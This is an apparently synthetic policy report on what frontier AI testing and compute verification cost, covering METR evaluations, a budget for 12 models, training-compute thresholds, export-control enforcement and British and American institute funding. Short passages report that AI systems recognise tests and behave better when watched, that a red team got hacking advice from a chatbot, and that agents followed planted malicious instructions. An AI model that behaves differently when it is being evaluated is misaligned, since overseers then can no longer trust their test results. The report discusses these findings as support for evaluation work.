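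AI can take over some of the work, such as reading records, but it is not yet good at designing tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The organiser of the novice trial says the main barrier to more trials is a lack of talented people, especially those who can run a complicated operation. If that is right, doubling the budget won't double the number of trials until someone has trained more people to run them.

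Some tests also need secure computers, either because the evaluators hold a model's weights or because the questions draw on classified knowledge about weapons. The US government already has these computers and the weapons experts. Khan argues that it lacks workable arrangements for security clearances and for sharing data between agencies, so test designers in one department may be unable to use another's knowledge. Fixing these problems requires officials' time more than equipment, and governments seldom publish what the equipment costs.

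### Cheaper answers, longer tests

The price of AI is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, reaching 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, cost about 30 cents a question, or $59 for the whole test. Less than 18 months later, another model could reach that score for 8 cents in total.

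Evaluators benefit only partly from falling prices because they can't choose a cheaper model. If the law requires a test of a new model, they have to run that model and pay whatever its developer charges. New models also tend to use more computing on each task. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per completed task had stopped falling because models that reason at length used more text per task, which outweighed the fall in the price of text. Both findings can be true, since Zhu measures the cost of completing a task, while Roodman and Bye measure the cheapest way to reach a fixed score. Zhu's measure is closer to an evaluator's bill. Cheaper models do help with supporting work, such as checking thousands of records for signs of cheating.

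Meanwhile, the tests have to get longer. On METR's original chart, the length of tasks the best models could complete doubled every four months, or grew eightfold in a year. If evaluators lengthen their tests at the same pace, and an agent's computing use rises in proportion, each attempt will need eight times as much computing every year. The human baselines will also take eight times as long, and experts' fees are not falling 13-fold.

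Evaluators also have to replace tests sooner. The tasks that METR added in January 2026 made its estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the plausible range fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But by the end of February, METR was describing the new suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the result for Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours but a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added much longer tasks in November. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

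A $2.9 million benchmark that lasts three years costs just under $1 million a year. If models outgrow it in one year, it costs more per year than the novice trial did. For an institute that has to keep up with the newest models, the savings on short tests are probably too small to make up for the higher annual cost.

### A budget for 12 models

A hypothetical national institute tests 12 frontier models a year. Each evaluation takes six people six weeks, so the year's evaluations take 432 person-weeks, or about ten full-time staff. Another 15 people would build and renew tests, and ten more would handle computing, security, contracts and management. The institute would pay $300,000 per person, including pensions, taxes and office costs.

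| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 35 people × $300,000 | $10.5 million |
| Short automated tests | 12 models × $20,000 | $0.24 million |
| Long agent tasks | 12 models × 20 tasks × 5 attempts × $1,000 | $1.2 million |
| Human baselines | 40 tasks × 3 people × 20 hours × $150 | $0.36 million |
| Trials with participants | 2 × $1.9 million | $3.8 million |
| Test sets from outside specialists | 2 × $1 million | $2 million |
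| Secure computing | A guess | $2 million |
| **Total** | | **$20.1 million** |

The $20,000 for short tests would pay for 25 passes at $800 each, enough to run eight benchmarks five times with each of five set-ups. The $1 million for a new test set lies between the prices of the two biology benchmarks. The total comes to about $1.7 million per model. Testing 24 models instead would require ten more evaluators and twice as many runs, but nothing else in the table would need to change. This would raise the total by $4.4 million and lower the cost per model to about $1 million.

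Expertise costs more than compute in this budget, with staff accounting for just over half of the total and model usage for 7%. If the price of model usage fell 13-fold and nothing else changed, the institute would save only $1.3 million. Raising the cost per employee to $450,000, to compete better with the companies, would add $5.3 million.

The total depends most on the assumed price of an attempt at a long task. At $10,000 per attempt, the limit METR set for its speed-up task, the long tasks would cost $12 million instead of $1.2 million, and the total would rise to $30.9 million. Model usage would then cost more than the staff. Doubling staff costs would add nearly as much, but a government is unlikely to do that, whereas tests are already getting longer. So expertise is the main cost for an institute that relies mostly on short tests, but it may not be for one that lets agents work for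 days. Developers could cover the difference with free credits, as OpenAI did for METR, but then the company under evaluation would decide how much testing the institute could do.

### What money can't yet buy

The budget pays only for tests that someone knows how to design, and no one yet knows how to design tests for loss of control or for AI speeding up its own development. OpenAI's blueprint proposes that companies evaluate both risks and that CAISI develop a way to measure how much AI contributes to its own progress.

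For loss of control, an evaluator needs to know what a model would do, as well as what it can do. According to METR's progress report, AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them, and they can and do behave better as a result. A good result may therefore come from a safe model or from one that has recognised the test, and the evaluator can't find out which by repeating the test. METR is considering highly realistic simulations, but doesn't know whether they are feasible. It is also looking for signs of test awareness in models' written reasoning and internal activity.

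One way to measure how much AI speeds up research is to give AI to some programmers and withhold it from others. METR did this in early 2025 and found that AI slowed experienced developers down. In a later study, the method no longer gave reliable results. Some developers refused to take part, or held back the tasks they expected AI to speed up most, so the data probably understated the benefit. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. Higher pay might bring back some of the developers who refused, but it wouldn't make the tasks easier to time.

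METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, using either the newer Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This result compares two models on one well-defined task, so it can't simply be applied to a whole company. If such tasks made up half of a laboratory's work and the other half went no faster, the laboratory would speed up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 1.8), or about 1.3.

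METR had far better access when it assessed Anthropic, and could study the company's own evidence. Newsroom America reports the main finding as a possible doubling of the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. But a bigger team would have had the same evidence to interpret. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

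Governments can pay for research into better methods, and Brundage and colleagues want companies and philanthropists to join them in funding it. The two highest of their four levels of assurance for audits are not yet technically feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can promise when such research will succeed. If a legislature required proof that a model could not escape human control before allowing its release, an honest evaluator would have to refuse to provide that proof, even with an unlimited budget.

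## What does it cost to check reports of computing power?

A government could probably check a developer's report of its computing power for about $130,000 if the developer opens its records, far less than it costs to test the model. That estimate, worked out below, covers the cost of a few people reading logs and visiting a data centre. The cost rises steeply if the developer is hiding chips, or if the data centre is in a country that won't admit inspectors. Some of the equipment needed in those cases does not exist yet.

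### Why laws count operations

A law on dangerous models has to say which models it covers, but nobody knows how dangerous a model is until someone has tested it. A developer can estimate training compute, the number of operations a training run will take, before the run begins, because it has to reserve chips in advance. A compute threshold also lets a small company see at once that it is exempt.

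Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold as posing a systemic risk. The threshold in the American state laws is ten times as high, at 10²⁶.

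Chips are also useful to a regulator because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out, a government can withhold them from a company that breaks the rules, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. The Board also says that the compute used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a fixed threshold soon covers models well behind the frontier, and the checker has more reports to read. Meanwhile, better algorithms get more capability from each operation, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold.

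In October 2023, US President Biden ordered developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces controls on chip exports, proposed in September 2024 to collect the reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS finalized the proposal.

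A second federal rule, from January 2025, used the same number for export controls. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS never enforced the requirement and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

### Two ways to count

The first method starts from the model. Training compute is roughly

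C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It then does about four more to work out how to adjust each parameter.

The second method starts from the machines:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

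Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training work. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the total is 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The first method should give a similar total, as it would for a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20.7 trillion tokens. This run is about six times the European threshold but below the American one, which the same cluster would take 145 days to reach.

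Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, for anyone to try both methods. The first method uses the model's 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, and gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta also reported 30.84 million chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of just under 10¹⁵ operations per second. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, so the two methods agree if average utilisation was about 35%. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43% while training was running, and interruptions could easily explain the difference.

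The first method is less reliable for newer ways of training. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction should be counted. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of attempts at a problem and learn from the successful ones, but the formula leaves out the computation used to write all those attempts. A checker with only the parameter and token counts could therefore get a figure much too low, and would need the machine records as well.

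### Hiding 84% of the work

The developer in the example would have to hide about 84% of its 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations to report fewer than 10²⁵. It could falsify any number in either formula, but each false number would conflict with other records.

| False claim | Records that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Only 3,200 chips took part | Purchase invoices, serial numbers, the log that assigns chips to jobs |
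| The run lasted 14 days | Electricity readings, job logs, dates on saved copies of the model |
| The chips ran at 6% of peak speed | Electricity readings, the training software's speed logs |
| The model learned from 3.3 trillion tokens | Dataset and storage records, training logs |
| The chips spent 84% of their time on other work | Job logs, records of customer traffic, interviews with engineers |

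If each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment draws 1.4 kilowatts, the cluster uses about 60 gigawatt-hours in 90 days, while 3,200 chips would use about ten. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, the cluster costs $86 million, while the reported run would have cost $14 million. The electricity supplier and the cloud company keep their own records, so the developer would need their help to make those records match a false report.

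The last claim in the table is the hardest to disprove. Developers use the same chips for training, experiments and serving customers, and these uses are hard to tell apart from electricity readings. The best evidence is in job logs that the developer keeps. An engineer who worked on the run would know if someone had altered the logs, which is one reason the UN Board lists whistleblower protection among its four methods of verification, along with audits, software and hardware.

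A developer might also stay under the threshold without lying, by defining training narrowly. California includes later fine-tuning in the total, and Europe's total can include compute used to generate artificial training data. A developer could still argue that an abandoned run or a separate model that produced useful data should not count. Such disputes would be about definitions, so the checker would need lawyers more than inspectors. The Commission's guidelines also allow a 30% margin of error, so a company that reports 9 × 10²⁴ might have used 1.17 × 10²⁵. No plausible definition or margin would remove 84% of an ordinary training run from the total.

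### What a checker can do with today's tools

A developer's own government already has the simplest tools, if the law lets it demand records and enter buildings. Suppose three people spend four weeks comparing the logs with invoices and electricity bills, and four people spend a week at the data centre. At the $300,000 a year assumed earlier for each employee, those 16 person-weeks would cost about $112,000. Travel and equipment would add $20,000, for a total of roughly $130,000. Checking 25 models a year would cost about $3.3 million, or less if several came from the same data centre.

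Inspectors can check a random sample of the chips on a developer's list instead of counting every one. If at least 10% of the serial numbers on the list are false, a sample of 29 has at least a 95% chance of including one, because the chance that all 29 are genuine is at most 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. For the same chance of catching a list with only 1% false entries, they would need to check about 300. A sample can show that listed chips are missing, for example because someone has smuggled them abroad, but it can't reveal chips that the developer left off the list.

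To check some reports of computing power, the checker needs records from the companies that sell and rent out chips. The UN Board compares cloud providers to banks, which have to identify their customers to prevent money laundering. But it warns that a developer can rent capacity in another jurisdiction, where the checker may have no right to request records. A customer could also split a large job between several providers so that each sees only a small part. The government would then have to pay someone to combine the providers' reports, and pay for agreements with other countries to share them.

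Software can make the developer's logs harder to falsify. As training proceeds, the developer can deposit a digital fingerprint of each saved copy of the model with the authority. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model, but a copy that is later altered will no longer match it. A checker could then rerun a short, randomly chosen stretch of training and see whether it leads from one saved copy to the next. This would expose a developer that presented a secretly trained model as the product of a short run. Rerunning 1% of the example training run would take 432,000 chip-hours, or about $860,000 at $2 an hour, though rerunning a tenth of that amount might be enough. Fingerprinting is routine, but reruns at this scale are still experimental. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, so the checker has to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

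### Hardware for checking a rival

Two governments that distrust each other can't rely on logs or guided tours. Each could use satellites to observe the other's data centres and their power supplies, but satellite images don't show what the chips are calculating. Checking the calculations would require equipment that both sides trust.

Some recent chips offer confidential computing, which runs a program in a sealed part of the chip. A developer could supply its model and an evaluator could supply its secret test questions, and both would see only the results. The UN Board says this already works for some kinds of verification, though probably not against every attack a state could mount. Another idea is to fit existing data centres with tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the cables between chips. These would show how much electricity the chips used and how they exchanged data,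 but not what they were computing. If this equipment cost $1,000 for each eight-chip server, which is only a guess, equipping the 20,000-chip cluster would cost $2.5 million. The two governments would also have to pay to inspect the monitors and protect them from tampering.

New chips could do more, by recording or even enforcing what they compute without revealing it. The Board reports that experts disagree completely about whether this would work between states. Optimists expect production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible. Even if the optimists are right about the design, installing the new chips in enough of the world's data centres would take several years.

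Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes, which doesn't require redesigning the AI chips, would install simple verification hardware in data centres and send some of its records for checking to a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected. If the neutral centre had 1% as many chips as the example cluster, and each cost $30,000, the chips would cost $6 million in total, and building and guarding the centre could well cost more.

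Their conclusion deserves some weight because they deliberately chose assumptions that made the problem hard. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies would be among the users. But five years is a long time in this field, and that period begins only when governments start paying for the work. A regulator that only wants to check companies on its own territory needs little of this equipment.

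### The agency that tracks the chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the closest thing to an existing inspectorate for AI chips. It licenses their export and investigates smuggling, as it does for many other goods with military uses. Its whole budget for the 2026 fiscal year was $235 million, according to Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The administration had requested $303 million and 830 positions in the bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President’s Budget Request* (2025).

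The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, including 290 more enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that staff had more cases and leads than they could handle (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The request would raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million, its positions from 299 to 669, and the number of enforcement officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65. Kessler also said that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", but the request would only slightly more than double its staff.

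An agency head asking for money has a reason to describe the staff as overworked, but outside evidence supports part of the complaint. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, reports heavy staff turnover and slower processing of licence applications. But Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that BIS's funding had roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, while funded positions rose from 403 to 585. Much of the recent increase went to controls against Russia and a new office for technology supply chains. The GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, which makes it hard for Congress to judge whether 669 enforcement positions would be too many or too few.

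Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Recent totals make that look plausible. Kessler told Congress that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and listed a single $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. But a few large cases account for much of the money, and there may not be another every year. The fines also go to the Treasury, so BIS can't use them to hire anyone unless Congress appropriates the money.

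### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't import advanced American chips could legally rent them in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that exception from 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

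"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. At 40% utilisation, those 750 chips would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than the laws on frontier training do, and BIS has many more data centres to consider.

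It also has to keep watching them. A data centre that starts serving a Chinese customer after the chips arrive needs a licence then. Those already serving one have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Operators must add together the capacity of linked sites. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so an inspector may have to find out whether a customer is ranking videos or training a model. Electricity readings alone won't show this. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the recipient has an American parent company and the exporter files reports.

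The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. But BIS has to do most of the enforcing, with a staff that Kessler had called overburdened four months earlier.

Suppose 200 data centres apply for licences. If each application takes 40 hours to review, the reviews take 8,000 hours, the work of about five full-time staff. If two officials then spend a week a year at each site, the visits take 400 person-weeks, the work of about nine people. BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad in July, so the visits would take more than a third of their time, and they also deal with every other controlled export. With 65 officials abroad, the visits would take about a seventh.

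The rule moves some of the work to industry by requiring data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers. An earlier rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), similarly requires an independent American laboratory to confirm the technical capabilities of chips before they are exported under its licences. Such duties reduce the government's costs, but a company that profits from a sale has little reason to look hard for grounds to cancel it. BIS therefore still needs enough inspectors to identify companies that haven't investigated their customers.

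### Nuclear and chemical inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and has verified the destruction of declared stockpiles. The figures for both agencies in this table are rounded and apply to the mid-2020s.

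| Body | Annual budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | About €160 million, plus voluntary contributions | About 300 inspectors |
| OPCW, whole organisation | Just over €80 million | About 100 inspectors |
| BIS enforcement unit, 2026 | $122 million | 299 positions |

The IAEA makes roughly 3,000 field visits a year to about 1,300 nuclear facilities and other sites. The OPCW inspected about 240 industrial sites a year before the pandemic. The IAEA's budget is about €500,000 per inspector and the OPCW's is about €800,000, because both also pay for laboratories, analysts and managers. At those rates, an AI inspectorate with 100 inspectors would cost €50 million to €80 million a year, about as much as renting the chips for the 90-day training run in the example.

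That comparison helps in judging whether governments could afford an inspectorate, but it is less useful for judging what an inspectorate would achieve. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, seal a container and return months later to see whether anyone has opened it. They can also wipe a surface and find particles left by earlier work. But a chip that helped to train an illegal model last month looks exactly like one that didn't. Without trustworthy logs or monitors, an inspector who visits once a year could miss a 90-day training run.

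The inspectors also depend on treaties. Almost every country has accepted IAEA safeguards or joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and so has agreed to declare certain sites and admit inspectors. No comparable treaty covers AI data centres. The EU's enforcement team of 38 can pursue companies that sell in Europe, but it has no right to enter a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia.

Even with a treaty, inspectors may look in the wrong places. Before 1991 the IAEA regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Governments responded by giving the agency wider rights to information and access, and it now uses satellite images extensively. It also receives intelligence from member states, whose spy agencies pay to collect it. An AI inspectorate looking for undeclared data centres would need similar help, and most of the cost would fall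 outside its own budget.

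## What have Britain and the United States paid for, and what did they get?

Britain spends about eight times as much on its government evaluator, AISI, as the United States spends on CAISI. AISI has used the money to hire more than 100 technical staff and test dozens of models. CAISI did useful work on about $10 million a year, but in 2026 it lost two directors within months and stopped publishing its findings. Neither body can make a developer hand over a model.

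| | AISI (Britain) | CAISI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department |
| Current annual budget | £60 million (about $80 million) | About $10 million |
| Possible increase | £120 million, over an unstated period | To $28 million in fiscal 2027, if Congress agrees |
| Who decides, and how often | Ministers, in a four-year plan | Congress, every year |
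| Technical staff | More than 100 | $10 million would pay about 33 people at $300,000 each |
| Published work | Regular research, a trends report and free testing software | Evaluations until 2026, then a halt by August |
| Power to compel access | None | None |

Some comparisons make the gap between British and American funding look wider than it is. A New York Times article, which The Star reprinted as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), compared £360 million of British funding with about $10 million for CAISI, but the British figure covers several years and the CAISI figure covers one. An Associated Press report published by ABC News in November compared annual budgets and gave a ratio of eight to one.

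Neither AISI's budget nor CAISI's includes everything its country spends on testing AI. CAISI's $10 million was part of the $55 million that Congress gave NIST for AI research and measurement in 2026, according to a letter to Congress from ARI (2026) and other groups. AISI also gets priority use of public computers worth more than £1.5 billion. The American economy is more than seven times the size of Britain's, so the gap between their budgets is far wider relative to national income.

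### Britain's four-year plan

AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026. The department allocated it £66 million for the financial year from April 2025 to March 2026 (DSIT, 2025). Money for the next four years came from the June 2025 Spending Review, in which the government set departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported a total of £240 million for AISI, which the department divided in October 2025 into £60 million a year until March 2030 (DSIT, 2025).

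DSIT described this as enough to "maintain current operations", but £60 million is 9% less than AISI had the year before. If inflation is 2.5% a year, £60 million in the last year of the plan would buy what about £54 million bought in 2025/26, a cut of 18% in real terms. Tests are also getting longer, so even a budget that kept the same staff would have paid for less testing of each new model.

The government changed course in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million to test new systems and develop technical standards. The Treasury did not say over how many years, though it did for some other parts of the package, such as £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute, listed in The Next Web's *UK puts £130m into AI cyber defence in a £600m+ AI package* (2026). City AM's *Budget 2026* (2026)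 also gave no period for the £120 million when the Chancellor, John Healey, presented the Budget on 28 October.

AISI's annual budget will depend on the period over which the money is paid. If AISI gets it in equal parts over the three full years left in the plan, its budget will rise to £100 million a year. Over five years, the increase would be only £24 million a year and would continue past the end of the plan. If it all came in one year, AISI would have £180 million and then go back to £60 million, which would suit buying equipment much better than hiring staff. Ministers probably intend something closest to the three-year option, since the existing plan ends in March 2030, but that is a guess.

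A four-year plan is also not fully binding, because Parliament still approves departments' spending every year. DSIT warned that its figures "should be treated as a guide", and kept the right to move money between years or away from disappointing work. In July 2026, nine months after DSIT published the plan, the Prime Minister abolished the department, divided its functions among others and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The fact sheet does not mention AISI's budget, but the £60 million a year seems to have continued after the move, because the Treasury called October's money "additional".

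### America's yearly appropriation

CAISI's funding must go through a longer process every year. The President sends Congress a request, committees in the House and Senate each draft their own version, the two chambers agree on one, and the President signs it. The fiscal year starts on 1 October whether or not they have finished. Congress did not settle the 2026 budget until January, more than a quarter of the way through the fiscal year.

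*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the executive branch was reviewing NIST's plan for spending its 2026 money, Congress was still working on the 2027 budget, and officials had begun preparing the 2028 request. CAISI's managers therefore had to defend one budget and draft another before they knew the result of the first.

For 2027 the administration asked for $28 million for CAISI, up from $11 million. (NIST's budget office uses a slightly higher starting figure than the $10 million that Congress set aside.) The extra money would pay for tests of commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, and for studies of Chinese models. But the administration also wanted to cut NIST's laboratory programmes, which include CAISI, from $844 million to $729 million. The rest of those programmes would lose about $132 million, or 16%. CAISI sits in NIST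 partly to draw on its expertise in measurement, which deep cuts to the rest of the agency could weaken.

By June a House committee had approved $725 million for the laboratories, slightly less than the administration wanted, but that total does not show how much would go to CAISI. In November, after the 2027 fiscal year had begun, AP still reported CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year.

A separate bill would establish CAISI in law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, $8 million a year less than the administration had requested. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to authorise five times as much, then withdrew it. He conceded that nobody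 yet knew how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure.

The full House and the Senate would still have to pass the bill, and an authorisation provides no money. But it could make CAISI harder to abolish, because an administration can reorganise an office that exists only by executive decision, while repealing a law would require Congress.

Few people in Washington openly oppose a bigger budget. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the House Science Committee in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported Obernolte's larger figure. A software trade association and the company Workday were among the signers of the ARI letter in April, and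 OpenAI made a similar request in its June blueprint. This support had not produced an appropriation when the fiscal year began.

### Hiring with one year's money

Funding that arrives partway through the fiscal year is hard to spend on staff. If Congress approved the full $28 million in January, CAISI would still have to advertise jobs, choose candidates and get many of them security clearances. If that took six months, the new staff would start in July, with three months of the fiscal year left. The extra $17 million would pay about 57 people for a full year at $300,000 each, but paying them for three months would cost only $4.3 million. CAISI would have to find another use for most of the rest, such as contracts or computing.

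The director would also have to decide whether to offer permanent jobs before knowing the 2028 budget. If the budget fell back to $11 million, there would be no money for any of the 57. A good engineer with an offer from an AI company will ask about that in the interview. A manager at AISI can point to a plan, though not a guarantee, that runs until 2030.

It is less clear how much of AISI's success comes from this advantage. The AI Security Institute had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by the end of March 2026, just before the first year of the four-year plan began in April. So it tripled its technical team on shorter allocations, one of which DSIT published four days into the year it covered. The announcement of the plan in June 2025 may have helped with recruitment in the last nine months of that period, but the growth was probably due mostly to the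 size of the budget and ministers' evident support.

CAISI's budget has also been steady. FedScoop reports that it received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. The yearly budget process let CAISI keep a small team but made it hard to promise anyone a place on a large one.

### What the British money bought

DSIT (2026) reported that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, signed access agreements with the major frontier developers and published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI had existed for about 29 months, so it was testing roughly 13 models a year. Its 2025/26 budget was worth about $89 million, or nearly $7 million per model. The hypothetical institute costed earlier would spend $20.1 million to test 12 models a year, about a quarter as much per model.

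The difference is mostly because AISI does a lot besides testing. It studies how to keep AI systems under human control, advises ministers and security agencies, and offers more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. It also maintains Inspect, a free software platform for running evaluations, which other testers can use instead of building their own. A count of models tested leaves out this work, and a government that wanted only the tests could pay much less.

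The Star describes how AISI's red team, the staff who attack models to find weaknesses, got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The wages for six hours' work are trivial, but Britain had to pay to have staff whom OpenAI trusted already in place when the model arrived. Having staff in place also mattered in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. It released its findings six days after the announcement, too soon for a country that had only begun recruiting that day to have hired anyone.

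Other findings depend directly on how much the evaluator spends on computing. AISI tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. An agent may run out of computing partway through on a small budget but finish on a larger one. In July AISI warned that cheaper tests could lead developers and governments to underestimate a model, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An evaluator has an obvious interest in saying so. But if the warning is right, a poorly funded institute might test a dangerous model and report that it was safe, which would be worse than testing fewer models.

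CAISI has produced useful results on a small budget. In September 2025 it published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. CAISI needed nobody's permission to test DeepSeek's models because their weights were public. The same month, OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

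So a budget one-eighth the size did not reduce useful discoveries in proportion. A few skilled people with access can find a serious flaw in a product. But they can't do this for every new model from every developer, or also run long cyber tests, build new tests and commission human trials. The $28 million request would cover the hypothetical institute described earlier even if it tested 24 models a year, which would cost $24.5 million. CAISI's current $10 million would not even pay for that institute's 35 staff.

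AISI's achievements are due only partly to its budget. The idea for the institute came from a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the then Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it had a connection to the companies before it hired any staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead a team at OpenAI. Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages elsewhere to take what some called a "tour of duty". Another country could match the £60 million and still fail to attract such people.

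Whether AISI has made models safer is the hardest thing to establish. AISI says it has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, and companies do try to close the gaps it reports. But the companies' own testers or outside researchers might have found some of those gaps anyway. Estimating AISI's contribution would require knowing how long each gap would have lasted without it, and the companies have published nothing that would make this possible.

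### The budget stayed the same and the reports stopped

CAISI published evaluations in 2025. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped, and in November AP reported that it still wasn't publishing. A lack of money is a poor explanation, because CAISI's funding barely changed between 2024 and 2026.

The obvious change was in CAISI's leadership. In April the government hired a director and fired that person within days. A replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST, an agency with a budget of more than a billion dollars, has also been CAISI's acting director.

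Publication may have stopped because someone senior decided to end it, or because there was nobody senior enough to approve it. Either explanation fits the facts better than overwork, though staff may also have had less time to write reports as new models kept coming and more officials wanted advice about them. Overwork usually makes publications late or rare but does not often end them all at once, and a finished report costs almost nothing to post online. AP gave no official reason.

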